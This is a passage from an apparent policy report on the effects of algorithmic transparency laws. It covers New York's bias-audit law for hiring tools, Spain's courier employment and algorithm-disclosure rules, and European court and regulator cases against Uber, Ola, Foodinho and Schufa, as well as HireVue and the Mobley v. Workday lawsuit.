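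Simple screening questions are also hard to classify. An employer may automatically reject anyone who lacks a licence or lives too far away, and few people would call one such question an AEDT. James Sherer, another lawyer, told Fleischer-Black that a company that combines enough of these questions in sufficiently sophisticated software might need an audit, but nobody knew how many it would take. *Auditing Work* points out that the definition covers only models in which software sets at least some of the weights, so it excludes a formula whose weights a manager typed in, even if the manager chose them to discriminate.

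The definition affected what some employers did, according to one auditor. Paul White, who audits companies' employment practices, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients put their audits aside after DCWP issued the final rules in April 2023. The clients said that people were involved enough in their decisions for the tool to fall outside the law. *Auditing Work* concludes more broadly that the narrower definition led most companies to consider their tools exempt. Seventeen interviews cannot establish that, because auditors mostly meet companies that are at least thinking about an audit. Employers' replies to the Cornell survey are consistent with that conclusion, but few employers answered and some may not have used such tools at all.

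### Why auditors struggled to get data

The calculations in a bias audit are easy, but auditors told the researchers that the data was hard to get. Vendors often hold the records, while the law places its duties on employers and does not require vendors to cooperate. Vendors may also worry about exposing applicants' details or their own technology. Two auditors said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their clients had kept them from getting the data. Another called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and said that the auditors had to be fairly aggressive to get what they needed. Some vendors allowed access only through an interface that limited what an auditor could see.

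Many employers did not know the sex or race of their applicants, and some wrongly took this as proof that they could not be biased. Software can disadvantage a group even when nobody has recorded who belongs to it. The rules prohibit auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors inferred both from names anyway.

One auditor described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the US population. If 1,000 people apply and the tool selects 200, this assumption implies that 100 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men were selected. Both selection rates are then 20%, so an applicant reading the audit would see a perfect impact ratio of 1, however the tool actually treated women and men.

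Even with good data, the auditor has to decide which records to include. DCWP's guidance gave little help with this, and one auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors who raised the problem said they would never select records that way, but they had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check because a published summary does not show which records an auditor left out.

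The same auditor objected to how the law chooses the comparison group. Analysts of discrimination traditionally decide which groups to compare before looking at the results, but Local Law 144 makes the group with the highest rate the benchmark, so the auditor can identify it only from the results. When there are many small groups, one may have the highest rate by chance, which makes every other group look worse by comparison. Standard tests of statistical significance require the comparison to be fixed in advance, so their results are misleading here. Another auditor said that DCWP's switch from average scores to the median had caused delays and extra work.

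Clients did not always welcome the results. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, saying that clients first suggested they must have sent the wrong data. Another said that some clients shared little data until the first results indicated a problem, then gave full access. This is modest evidence that an audit can get a company's attention before anything is public.

### Four kinds of auditor

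The law specifies who may not be an auditor, but little about what an auditor should do beyond calculating the ratios. *Auditing Work* found that the people working under the law had settled into four roles, with some firms filling more than one.

| Role | What the client receives |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Help with collecting and organising data before an audit |
| Audit | The impact ratios and the report that the employer has to summarise in public |
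| Audit-related advice | Guidance on the results and ways to reduce a disparity |
| Certification | A check that someone conducted an audit properly |

The participants disagreed about whether one firm should provide several of these services. Some thought an auditor who also gives advice is no longer independent, and two who worked on preparation refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. Others replied that they could not do a good audit unless they first helped the client sort out its data. Two participants pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York's rules bar anyone who helped develop a tool from auditing it, but it is unclear how much advice on repairing a tool counts as helping to develop it.

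Many of the auditors had worked for their clients before. Some employers did early audits in-house, on the theory that another department could count as independent. DCWP's final rules don't allow this. These attempts suggest that some companies understood little of the law or expected the city to do little checking.

Participants also reported benefits that readers cannot see in the published audits. Several said that the law gave them an opening to sell clients broader help with managing AI, such as staff training and better records. One said that the audit had forced clients to describe a system in a single document, which often gave staff a common vocabulary for discussing it. Another had seen employees realise that they were entitled to a say in how their company used AI. If these accounts are right, organisations changed internally, and the changes did not depend on the public reading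 the audits. But the accounts come from the people who sold the services, and two of them said that the broader work paid better than the audits.

Job applicants had no equivalent adviser. One participant said the firm cared about candidates but could not be expected to satisfy their needs and the client's at the same time. Two others doubted that an applicant could use a notice and a table of ratios to decide whether to apply. A fourth thought a rejected applicant would find it practically impossible to prove a complaint to DCWP.

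### Audits that employers paid for and did not publish

Several auditors told the researchers about clients who had commissioned an audit of a tool covered by the law, then declined to post the audit. Groves and *Null Compliance* both report this, but from the same interviews. Fleischer-Black's article is not fully independent either, because two lawyers it quotes, White and Jey Kumarasamy, are on Groves's list of participants. None of these publications gives the number of clients or missing audits.

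Some unpublished audits are legal. White's clients did not publish theirs because they had concluded that the final rules did not cover them. Other employers may have stopped using a tool after seeing its audit results. The auditors in *Null Compliance* said that the tools were in scope, which suggests that some clients broke the law. However, the auditors may not have known whether a client kept using the tool.

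The incentives make such behaviour plausible. A participant who had worked for a vendor told Groves that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight", because a low ratio could become grounds for a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* suggests that a company's lawyers may consider a fine under Local Law 144 less risky than handing evidence to a federal agency or a rejected applicant. A discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. Other clients waited to see whether the city would enforce the law. Some participants doubted in 2023 that it would, and the State Comptroller's review later supported their doubts.

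Some employers looked for other ways around publication. Sherer told Fleischer-Black that some may have read "publish" to mean giving the summary to active candidates rather than making it public. This reading is hard to defend, because the rules require the summary or a link to it on the employer's website. Kumarasamy had sat in on discussions about whether to stop using AI tools for New York jobs, but did not know whether any of those companies had done so. Another lawyer thought the city was too important a labour market for many employers to treat separately. Sherer added that leaving out New York's diverse applicants could worsen a company's ratios elsewhere.

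An audit that a company withheld may still have had an effect. The company could read a bad result, press its vendor for a better model and keep the matter private. Some auditors wanted to help clients get better models, but the law gave them no role beyond repeating the audit. *Auditing Work* describes clients who accepted bad results but gives no example of one that repaired or dropped a tool because of an audit.

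Groves also treats the small number of published audits, about 20 by March 2024 in a city with some 200,000 employers, as proof that the fines were too low. The count cannot prove this, because nobody knows how many of those employers the law covers. The interviews are better evidence, because some interviewees said why their clients held back.

### How Spain's couriers became employees

Most developments in Spain since 2021 concern the employment status of couriers. Fairwork (2025), an international project that rates working conditions on digital platforms, gives the fullest account. Its Spanish team, from the Complutense University of Madrid and the University of Valladolid, interviewed 56 workers from seven platforms in Madrid and Barcelona and received evidence from three of the companies. A foundation linked to the union CCOO paid for the study and advised on it, so the study was more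 likely to reflect the union's view, though many of the main facts are public.

After Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a Glovo courier was an employee, several platforms removed app features that the court had treated as signs of an employer's control. They then argued that the ruling described an outdated system. Their effort to avoid employing couriers is one of the clearest cases in Spain of companies redesigning software in response to legal pressure.

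Companies responded differently to the rider law, which was supposed to settle whether couriers were employees. Just Eat, which had never relied on self-employed couriers, supported it. Deliveroo left Spain. Glovo, the market leader, kept its couriers self-employed and insisted that its redesigned app made this lawful. By May 2024, labour inspectors had reclassified about 41,000 people who had worked for Glovo as employees. According to Fairwork, the ministry said that by 2025 Glovo owed €265 million in social security contributions, which the company was contesting in court. *Empowering Collective Bargaining in the Platform Economy with Data and Algorithms* (Rodríguez Fernández, Cruces Aguilera and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure of €205 million, which also includes fines. The dates of the two estimates probably explain some of the difference.

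Financial pressure alone did not persuade Glovo to employ its couriers. In 2023 Spain amended its criminal code so that employers who persist in hiring people under unlawful arrangements can be imprisoned for up to six years. Prosecutors in Barcelona brought charges over the couriers in June 2024, and a court summoned Glovo's chief executive. In December 2024 the company announced that it would employ its couriers, and it completed the transition in July 2025. It hired about 14,000 directly and left an unknown number with subcontractors. Couriers then formed their first works council at Glovo, in Pamplona.

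Uber Eats, which has about a fifth of the market, at first adapted to the law by hiring couriers through temporary employment agencies. In March 2022 it published an open letter urging the labour minister to enforce the law against everyone. Yet by October 2025 it was the only large delivery platform that still relied on self-employed couriers, and the Labour Inspectorate had opened investigations. Uber Eats may have reversed course because a company that complies while its main rival doesn't has higher costs. Just Eat made a similar complaint in 2024, when it sued Glovo for €295 million, alleging unfair competition.

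Employment brought minimum pay, sick leave and the right to elect representatives, but it did not help everyone. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues cite one estimate that the number of employed couriers doubled from 5,464 in May 2021 to 10,980 in August 2022. They also cite Dolado, Jánez and Wellschmied, who found that the law increased employment contracts but lowered these workers' wages. Fairwork adds that part-time contracts are common and that some couriers would rather be self-employed because they could work more hours. Migrants without a work permit, who had been able to rent someone else's account, risk losing that income.

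One courier, whom Fairwork calls Jorge, had started on a rented account and sometimes worked 70 to 80 hours a week for Glovo. He opposed the rider law but also wanted a higher minimum payment per order and accident insurance. After a cycling accident, he first worried about whether the customer would get the order and whether Glovo would penalise him.

### What the algorithm clause has contributed

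None of this required a works council to learn how an algorithm worked. Unions had filed more than 50 lawsuits over couriers' status before the Supreme Court's ruling, when Article 64.4(d) did not yet exist. The later pressure on Glovo came from inspectors, prosecutors and the ministry. The table separates the main changes by their likely cause.

| Change | Main cause | Possible role of the algorithm clause |
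|---|---|---|
| Glovo employs about 14,000 couriers (July 2025) | The employment presumption, inspections and a criminal case | None apparent |
| Glovo's couriers elect their first works council (2025) | Employee status | None, but the council can now use the clause |
| Uber Eats still uses self-employed couriers (October 2025) | The company has not accepted that the presumption applies | None, since these couriers have no council to inform |
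| Just Eat agrees to rules on algorithms (December 2021) | Bargaining with CCOO and UGT | Some influence is plausible |

In food delivery, the algorithm clause therefore could not do much until the employment presumption succeeded. For almost four years, Just Eat was the only large platform with an obvious recipient for the information the clause required. In other industries, where most workers were already employees, companies could have been informing their works councils from the start.

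It is hard to find out how many companies complied, because they give the information privately and no public registry exists. According to Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues, no official body had assessed the results of the rider law by May 2025. Fairwork reports that in the delivery sector, the labour ministry, which wrote the clause, and the main unions, which negotiated it, were still worried about limited algorithmic transparency in 2025.

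The agreement that Just Eat signed with CCOO and UGT on 17 December 2021 contains the best-documented gains. It provides for human oversight of algorithmic decisions and prohibits the discriminatory use of personal data. It also gives workers' representatives access to a person responsible for supervising the systems. This goes beyond the right to information in Article 64.4(d). The parties renewed the agreement in 2025, by which time Just Eat's workforce had more than 20 representative bodies and about 100 representatives.

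The unions reached this agreement four months after the clause took effect, so the law may have helped make algorithms a subject of bargaining. But Just Eat was already unusually willing to bargain, and it had a commercial reason to look better than Glovo. Fairwork cites the agreement as an example of what bargaining can achieve, but does not attribute it to anything the company had disclosed.

Rules on paper may also fail to make the software understandable to couriers. Fairwork awards a point to platforms whose contracts contain no unfair terms. One condition is that the platform documents, in language workers can understand, the data and calculations it uses to set pay, rate people or assign jobs. None of the seven platforms earned the point, including Just Eat, whose overall score of 7 out of 10 was the highest. The point has other conditions, such as fair notice of contract changes,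 and Fairwork withholds it when evidence is missing, so Just Eat may explain its calculations better than this result suggests.

A deeper problem is that the employer doesn't always run the algorithm. Drivers who work through Uber or Cabify in Spain are mostly employees of separate companies that hold the vehicle licences. A works council at one of those companies has a right to information from its own employer, but Uber's software shapes the working day. Glovo's subcontracted couriers are in a similar position. Nurses who find hospital shifts through the app Livo often have contracts of only a day or two, so they have little chance to deal with a council.

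Auditors in New York had the same difficulty when they asked vendors for data. In both places, lawmakers put the duty on the employer, and the company that understood the software had less reason to answer. Article 64.4(d) doesn't explain how a subcontractor should get the information from a platform.

Councils have other rights that could make the information more useful. Fairwork notes that employers must consult them before certain collective dismissals and major changes to working conditions. Councils can also give their opinion in advance on systems that affect working time, pay or incentives. On a broad reading of the law, a council could use these rights to question an algorithm, whereas Article 64.4(d) alone only entitles it to information about one.

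### What couriers and drivers learned from their own data

The research by Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues was part of GDPoweR, an EU-funded project in Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain. The project tried to link the GDPR's individual right of access to collective bargaining. Between January 2024 and May 2025, researchers in these countries held workshops where couriers and ride-hailing drivers learned how to request their data. Workers could then donate the files to the project. The researchers cleaned the files, charted some of them, and went through the results with the workers who had donated them. They then asked the same workers how they felt about the data collection and what they wanted from unions.

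Spain was a good place to try this because collective agreements already covered some of the workers. The Spanish team worked with people from Glovo and Just Eat, and from two companies that employ drivers for Uber and Cabify. The drivers' requests went to those two companies because the platforms did not employ them.

Many workers did not know they could ask for their data, and were afraid of what might happen if they asked. They also knew little about how algorithmic decisions affected their working conditions. Jorge's fear that Glovo would penalise him for an accident helps to explain the reluctance to ask, since a worker who doesn't know how the software rates him can't rule out being penalised for a request. The researchers warn that they received few responses and that their results do not represent platform work as a whole. They recruited participants through the unions, so workers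 with no union contact may know even less.

Glovo and Just Eat did provide data, and the researchers thanked them but called it limited. Just Eat's files covered shifts, deliveries, absences, breaks and sanctions, which was enough to check whether the company had followed parts of its collective agreement. For one courier, the researchers could compare the hours worked between November 2022 and July 2024 with the hours the agreement allowed. They could also see how many days in a row someone had worked between rest periods.

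This use of access differs from most of the tests in the previous section. A courier's spreadsheet of shifts shows how long the weeks were, and if an agreement limits working hours, a union can use the same data to check whether the company complied. This works even if the data do not explain the algorithm, and access requests rarely produce an explanation.

### Whether unions use information better than individuals do

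Lawmakers who give information to a works council assume that it can do more with it than a single worker could. The Spanish evidence partly supports this assumption. The researchers say that without CCOO and UGT they could not have met the workers or won their trust, so the unions made even the individual right easier to use. Unions also had the money and patience to bring dozens of cases over couriers' status, and they could check the data against their agreement at Just Eat. The African content moderators who obtained their contracts through access requests also had a union's help.

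The evidence is much weaker on whether the information itself was decisive. The unions' biggest victory, the reclassification of couriers, depended on showing that platforms directed the work. The courts could see this from how the platforms set rates, hours and penalties, without anyone having a formal right to the algorithm's parameters. At Just Eat, the unions won a say over algorithms from a company that already accepted the unions as partners. It is quite possible that they would have won the same clauses without Article 64.4(d), or that the new right strengthened their bargaining position, and we cannot tell which from one agreement.

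New York offers a rough contrast, because its law makes audit results public without directing them to any particular group. The only specialists it requires are auditors, whom the employer chooses and pays. No organisation is responsible for reading the audits on behalf of applicants, who share no workplace and often never learn of one another. But the New York and Spanish laws differ in so many other ways that the contrast cannot isolate the effect of having a representative. Spanish workers also have unusually strong institutions, with collective agreements covering about 92% of employees in 2023.

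Glovo should be a harder test of the disclosure mandate than Just Eat was, because it spent years resisting the idea that its couriers were employees. Its new works council can demand the rules the app uses to assign orders. If the council gets those rules and uses them to change pay or shifts, it will be much harder to credit the result to a friendly employer.

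## Court rulings and documented changes by companies

When someone enforces a disclosure right, a court or regulator records what the company withheld and what it had to do about it. These cases can therefore show how a right can change a company, but not how often it does, because people who give up after an unanswered letter never get a judgment. Most of the people who won had support from a union, a campaign group or a determined lawyer.

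In Europe, people who won their cases mostly got an order for an explanation, often years after they had lost the job or the loan. Uber and the German credit agency Schufa made the clearest changes to their systems. Uber stopped deactivating drivers automatically, and Schufa replaced its scoring formula. In both cases, the right of access was one of several pressures on the company.

### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

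Drivers from other countries sued Uber in the Netherlands because its European headquarters are there. They also sued Ola, a rival ride-hailing app. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that pools workers' data, supported the cases. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a book chapter about them, treats the cases as strategic litigation, meaning the backers wanted to set precedents as well as win remedies for the drivers.

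The first rulings, in March 2021, were mixed. The Amsterdam District Court did not find that Uber had dismissed drivers by algorithm, according to DP Tribune. But it rejected Uber and Ola's argument that drivers abused the right of access by organising to pool their data. It also found that Ola had used software alone to make deductions from one driver's earnings. LatestLaws reports that Ola also had to give drivers the data used to produce their "fraud probability score" and the data used to produce the earnings profile that influenced who got work.

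In April 2021 the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers, as described in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This was a default judgment, although it looks like the strongest result in the litigation. Uber had not defended the case, so the court never weighed Uber's evidence about human review.

The drivers appealed against the March rulings, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases on 4 April 2023. The table draws on *April 2023*, a set of case summaries from WageIndicator, a foundation that tracks pay and labour law.

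| Case | Who sued | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, deactivations | Three UK drivers and one from Portugal | Why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud |
| Uber, data access | Six UK drivers | How Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices in advance and averaged ratings |
| Ola | UK drivers | How Ola produced fraud scores and earnings profiles and allocated journeys |

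The drivers largely won. The court held that several of the companies' practices were automated decisions under the GDPR, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the fraud cases. According to TaxiPoint, the judges called this review little more than a "symbolic act" and ordered Uber to disclose the factors in its decisions and their relative weights. Drivers had to receive enough information to understand why they had lost their accounts. The court also refused to let the companies withhold relevant information as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

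Uber did not fully comply with the appeal court's order. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had adequately explained its decision to one driver but not to two others, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). The order carried a penalty of €4,000 a day. The total had reached €584,000 and was still growing, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

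The two drivers had a large financial claim against Uber because they had asked for an explanation and the penalties were payable to them. The penalties were a far stronger incentive to answer than New York's fines, which go to the city. But they were for Uber's failure to explain the dismissals and did not compensate the drivers for lost work. An order to explain a dismissal also does not reverse it. The third driver received an explanation that satisfied the court but no penalty payment, so his gain from years of litigation was knowing why he had been dismissed.

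### From a French complaint to an €825 million fine

A separate group of Uber drivers took their case to a regulator. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped drivers in France ask for data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 of them. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, which has fined Uber three times as a result. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's account, gives the dates and reasons:

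- €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly
- €290 million in July 2024, for sending drivers' data outside the EU
- €824,990,000 in August 2026, for automated decisions about drivers

The last of these is the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. It covers 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for instance because they seemed to take detours to raise the fare. The software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and sometimes removed them permanently. The Dutch authority found that nobody at Uber took part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

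Uber disputes much of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company told Reuters its suspensions were usually brief and it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe who were deactivated over low ratings in 2021. That is a small share of the about 120,000 people who drove for Uber in Europe at the time of the infringements behind the 2023 fine, but it leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud.

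The authority says that Uber has stopped the practice, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. This is the best evidence in the drivers' cases that a company changed how it makes decisions, though the fine cannot have caused the change. If Uber stopped when the infringement period ended, in 2022, it did so before the appeal court's ruling and any of these three fines. The complaint and the first lawsuits were already under way and may have contributed. Uber may also have wanted to reduce its legal risk in other disputes over whether its drivers were employees.

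The Dutch regulator's notice *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations* also records that Uber had taken "improvement measures" by the time of the first fine. Companies often repair a problem while an investigation is under way, so counting fines may understate what a right of access achieves. Regulators may also collect much less than they announce, since Uber is contesting all three of its fines and courts have reduced or annulled many others.

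The fines do not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation, about six years after the original complaint. The access requests mattered here mainly because they helped a group of drivers assemble a complaint that a regulator could investigate.

### Foodinho and the limits of an order

In June 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million after inspecting how the company managed its couriers. Foodinho's software scored couriers and gave those with high scores first choice of shifts. The Garante found that the company had not explained the system properly or given couriers a way to have a person review its decisions. It ordered Foodinho to correct both failings, check that its data were accurate and relevant, and prevent customer ratings from producing discriminatory results.

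In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in a case involving more than 35,000 couriers. It had opened the investigation after a courier died in a road accident in Florence and the company sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account. The scoring and order-assignment systems still lacked proper safeguards for human review. This time, the Garante also banned the company from using facial recognition to check couriers' identities and ordered it to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks an account.

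Inspectors can examine a system's design without waiting for a courier to make a request. But three years after the first order, the regulator found some of the same failings at Foodinho, so an order to change an algorithm is weak evidence that the algorithm changed. A researcher who looked only at the 2021 decision would probably have counted the case as a success.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

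The outcome of the Amsterdam cases depended on whether Uber's staff had really reviewed the software's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a different problem, which arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The case involved Schufa, which holds data on about 68 million people in Germany and sells scores that predict whether they will pay their debts.

In July 2018 a woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for a €5,000 loan. Schufa gave the lender a score of 85.96%, which meant a "significantly increased to high risk", although Schufa's records showed no missed payments. The lender refused the loan. When OQ asked Schufa for an explanation, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not Schufa, made the decisions.

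The German court that heard OQ's case saw a gap in the law that could leave her with no right to an explanation. If the lender alone was treated as making the decision, Schufa did not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how Schufa had calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) closed this gap in December 2023. It read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score, and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score had the significant effect that Article 22 requires.

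The reasoning could also matter in hiring. A vendor whose score determines which applicants a recruiter sees might owe those applicants an explanation, even though the employer sends the rejection. That would help in places like New York and Spain, where the disclosure duty falls on an employer that doesn't control the software.

However, the ruling leaves applicants with something difficult to prove. The Higher Regional Courts in Munich and Nuremberg held in 2025 that a claimant must show that the score determined the particular decision, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Some lower courts have been more generous, including Leipzig's Regional Court, which thought it enough that a score might play a determining role. Under the stricter view, a rejected customer needs to know how the lender uses the score before she has a right to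 an explanation of it, and usually only the lender knows that.

### What "meaningful information" must contain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet's only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy.

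CK had already won a ruling against the company in October 2019, when an Austrian court found that it had broken the GDPR. The decision became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

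An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed demanding disclosures, including the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let CK check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to supply scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU recognised a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how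 much a change in her data would have changed the result.

In the earlier example, a job applicant scored 43 out of 100. Under this approach, the employer might tell her that the pass mark was 50 and that a second year of sales experience would have raised her score to 52. She could use that to contest the decision, if the employer had overlooked a job on her CV, or to decide what to do next. She would learn much less from a table of coefficients.

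A company can easily make an explanation like this selective. The employer could mention her experience and leave out that a different postcode would have had the same effect. The expert's list would have made such an omission easier to catch. The Court did not require companies to give people everything they need to test an explanation, although people can separately obtain their own data and check that it is correct.

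If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, adds that a country may not make it a rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian law did. Companies can still protect secrets, but they can no longer decide alone what counts as one. CCOO's lawyers argue for much the same procedure under Spain's algorithm clause.

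This ruling came more than five years after CK's first victory. An ordinary customer would not spend that long on a €10 phone contract, so the ruling is valuable mainly for what it lets other people demand.

### Schufa's new score

OQ's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled for her on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after her request. The state data protection authority had rejected her complaint in 2020, and the court told it to act against Schufa. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) summarises the judgment as requiring Schufa to explain her particular score, not just give general information about scoring. According to PPC Land, Schufa must rank the factors by their influence, say how changes in her data would alter the score, and explain why 85.96% meant high risk, but it may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court allowed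 an appeal.

On 17 March 2026, Schufa replaced its credit score with one based on 12 criteria instead of about 250. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026), a client alert from PwC's German law firm, describes the new model in detail. The score runs from 0 to 999, and people can calculate it themselves from published points. For example, someone with no payment problems on record gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who has just settled a debt gets 100, rising to 152 after two years. People can see their data and score in a free online account, and businesses that adopt the model see the same score.

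This is a much larger change than the court ordered, and its cause is disputed. Schufa describes it as voluntary. According to slides from a talk by Blasek (2025), the company says its transparency drive began in 2022, before the Court of Justice ruled, and drew on a 2018 report by government advisers. Huertas notes that commentators thought the rulings had made greater openness practically unavoidable.

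OQ complained in October 2018, and the Wiesbaden court referred her case to Luxembourg in October 2021, so Schufa knew of the legal threat before 2022. The dates therefore don't show that it reformed independently of the litigation. A reasonable reading is that the litigation made reform more urgent and that Schufa also had commercial and political reasons for it. The reform also affected the litigation, because the Wiesbaden judges cited Schufa's plan for a transparent score as a reason to doubt that it needed so much secrecy about the old one.

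The reform's benefit to consumers is less clear. According to Schufa's own figures, 83% of people stay in the same risk class, 9% move up and 8% move down. Only about a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had switched to the new one by March 2026, so many people can now calculate a score that their bank doesn't yet use. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028.

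*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints made between March and May 2026. People reported that their scores fell when the scoring system changed, although their finances had not, and that Schufa's replies ignored their specific questions. One man with more than €300,000 in accessible funds and no debts scored 695. The federation selected striking cases from its advice centres and warns that they do not show how common such problems are.

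Several of these complaints were possible only because Schufa had published its criteria. People objected that they lost points for moving house, for changing to a cheaper provider or for never having had a credit card. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Under the old system, he might not have known that it affected his score. However, the disclosure did not oblige Schufa to drop criteria that consumers thought unfair.

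### When a company may refuse a request

The Court of Justice also set a limit on access requests in 2026. A man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

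According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its 19 March ruling, a company may refuse even a person's first request for access to their data if it can prove that the person made the request only to create grounds for a compensation claim. A public record of many similar requests and claims can count as evidence. To receive compensation, a person must show actual damage, which can include uncertainty about what has happened to their data, and their own conduct must not have been the main cause.

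The ruling concerns invented grievances, and the burden of proof is on the company. The ruling should not stop a dismissed driver from asking how an app assessed him, even if he plans to sue, because the Court accepts checking whether a company used his data lawfully as a valid purpose. Researchers who open accounts solely to test companies may face more refusals, although they too are checking compliance and do not normally ask for money. The practical risk is that companies will cite the ruling against people who lack the time and legal knowledge to argue back.

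### HireVue's withdrawal of facial analysis

The best-known change by a hiring vendor was at HireVue, a US company that sells software for recorded job interviews. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The Illinois video-interview law had taken effect a year earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the law caused the change.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue for unfair and deceptive practices. Researchers and journalists had also criticised the idea that a face reveals how well someone will do a job. HireVue said its own research had found that visual analysis added little to what it could learn from an applicant's words. It published the results of an outside audit at the same time.

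The terms of the Illinois law are also evidence that it was not the main reason HireVue dropped facial analysis. The law's duties apply to any AI analysis of the videos, and HireVue went on analysing speech, so its clients still had to notify applicants in Illinois. Dropping facial analysis relieved them of almost none of their duties under the law. The law may have contributed indirectly, by drawing attention to the practice and forcing employers to tell applicants about it, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did.

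Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gave HireVue a more direct reason for its decision, though the company did not name it as the reason. The act requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's facial geometry, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Applicants sued HireVue under the act in 2022 over earlier interviews, and in February 2024 a federal judge in Chicago let most of the case proceed. The video-interview law gives applicants no express right to sue and sets no damages, so it would have given a company's lawyers less reason to worry.

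### Mobley v. Workday: disclosure through a discrimination suit

Applicants can also force a vendor to disclose information by suing, even without a transparency law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of hiring systems. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in California in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

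Workday argued that it was not the plaintiff's prospective employer and so could not be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, and in July she ordered Workday to identify customers that had used certain AI features. Workday denies that its software discriminated, and none of these rulings decided whether it did.

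In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. A court can order a vendor to disclose far more than Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish, including how the tool works and which employers used it. The vendor also can't avoid the demand by deciding that its product is not an AEDT. But Mobley first had to get past Workday's attempts to have the case dismissed, with little evidence beyond his rejections and their timing. An applicant who had applied for five jobs would not have seen a pattern in them. Much of the evidence disclosed in a lawsuit may also stay confidential, so later applicants may not learn from it.

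## Experiments and impact evaluations

A court ruling covers what happened to one company. To learn whether a law had wider effects, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate of how any of the four mandates affected who gets hired, how companies use algorithms or working conditions.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that tell applicants about AI and observe what they do, and from older disclosure laws in other fields. Most of the experiments find that telling applicants about AI deters some of them, usually a few percent. The older laws had mixed results, and later research has undermined the best-known success, restaurant hygiene grades.

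### What a study of Local Law 144 would need

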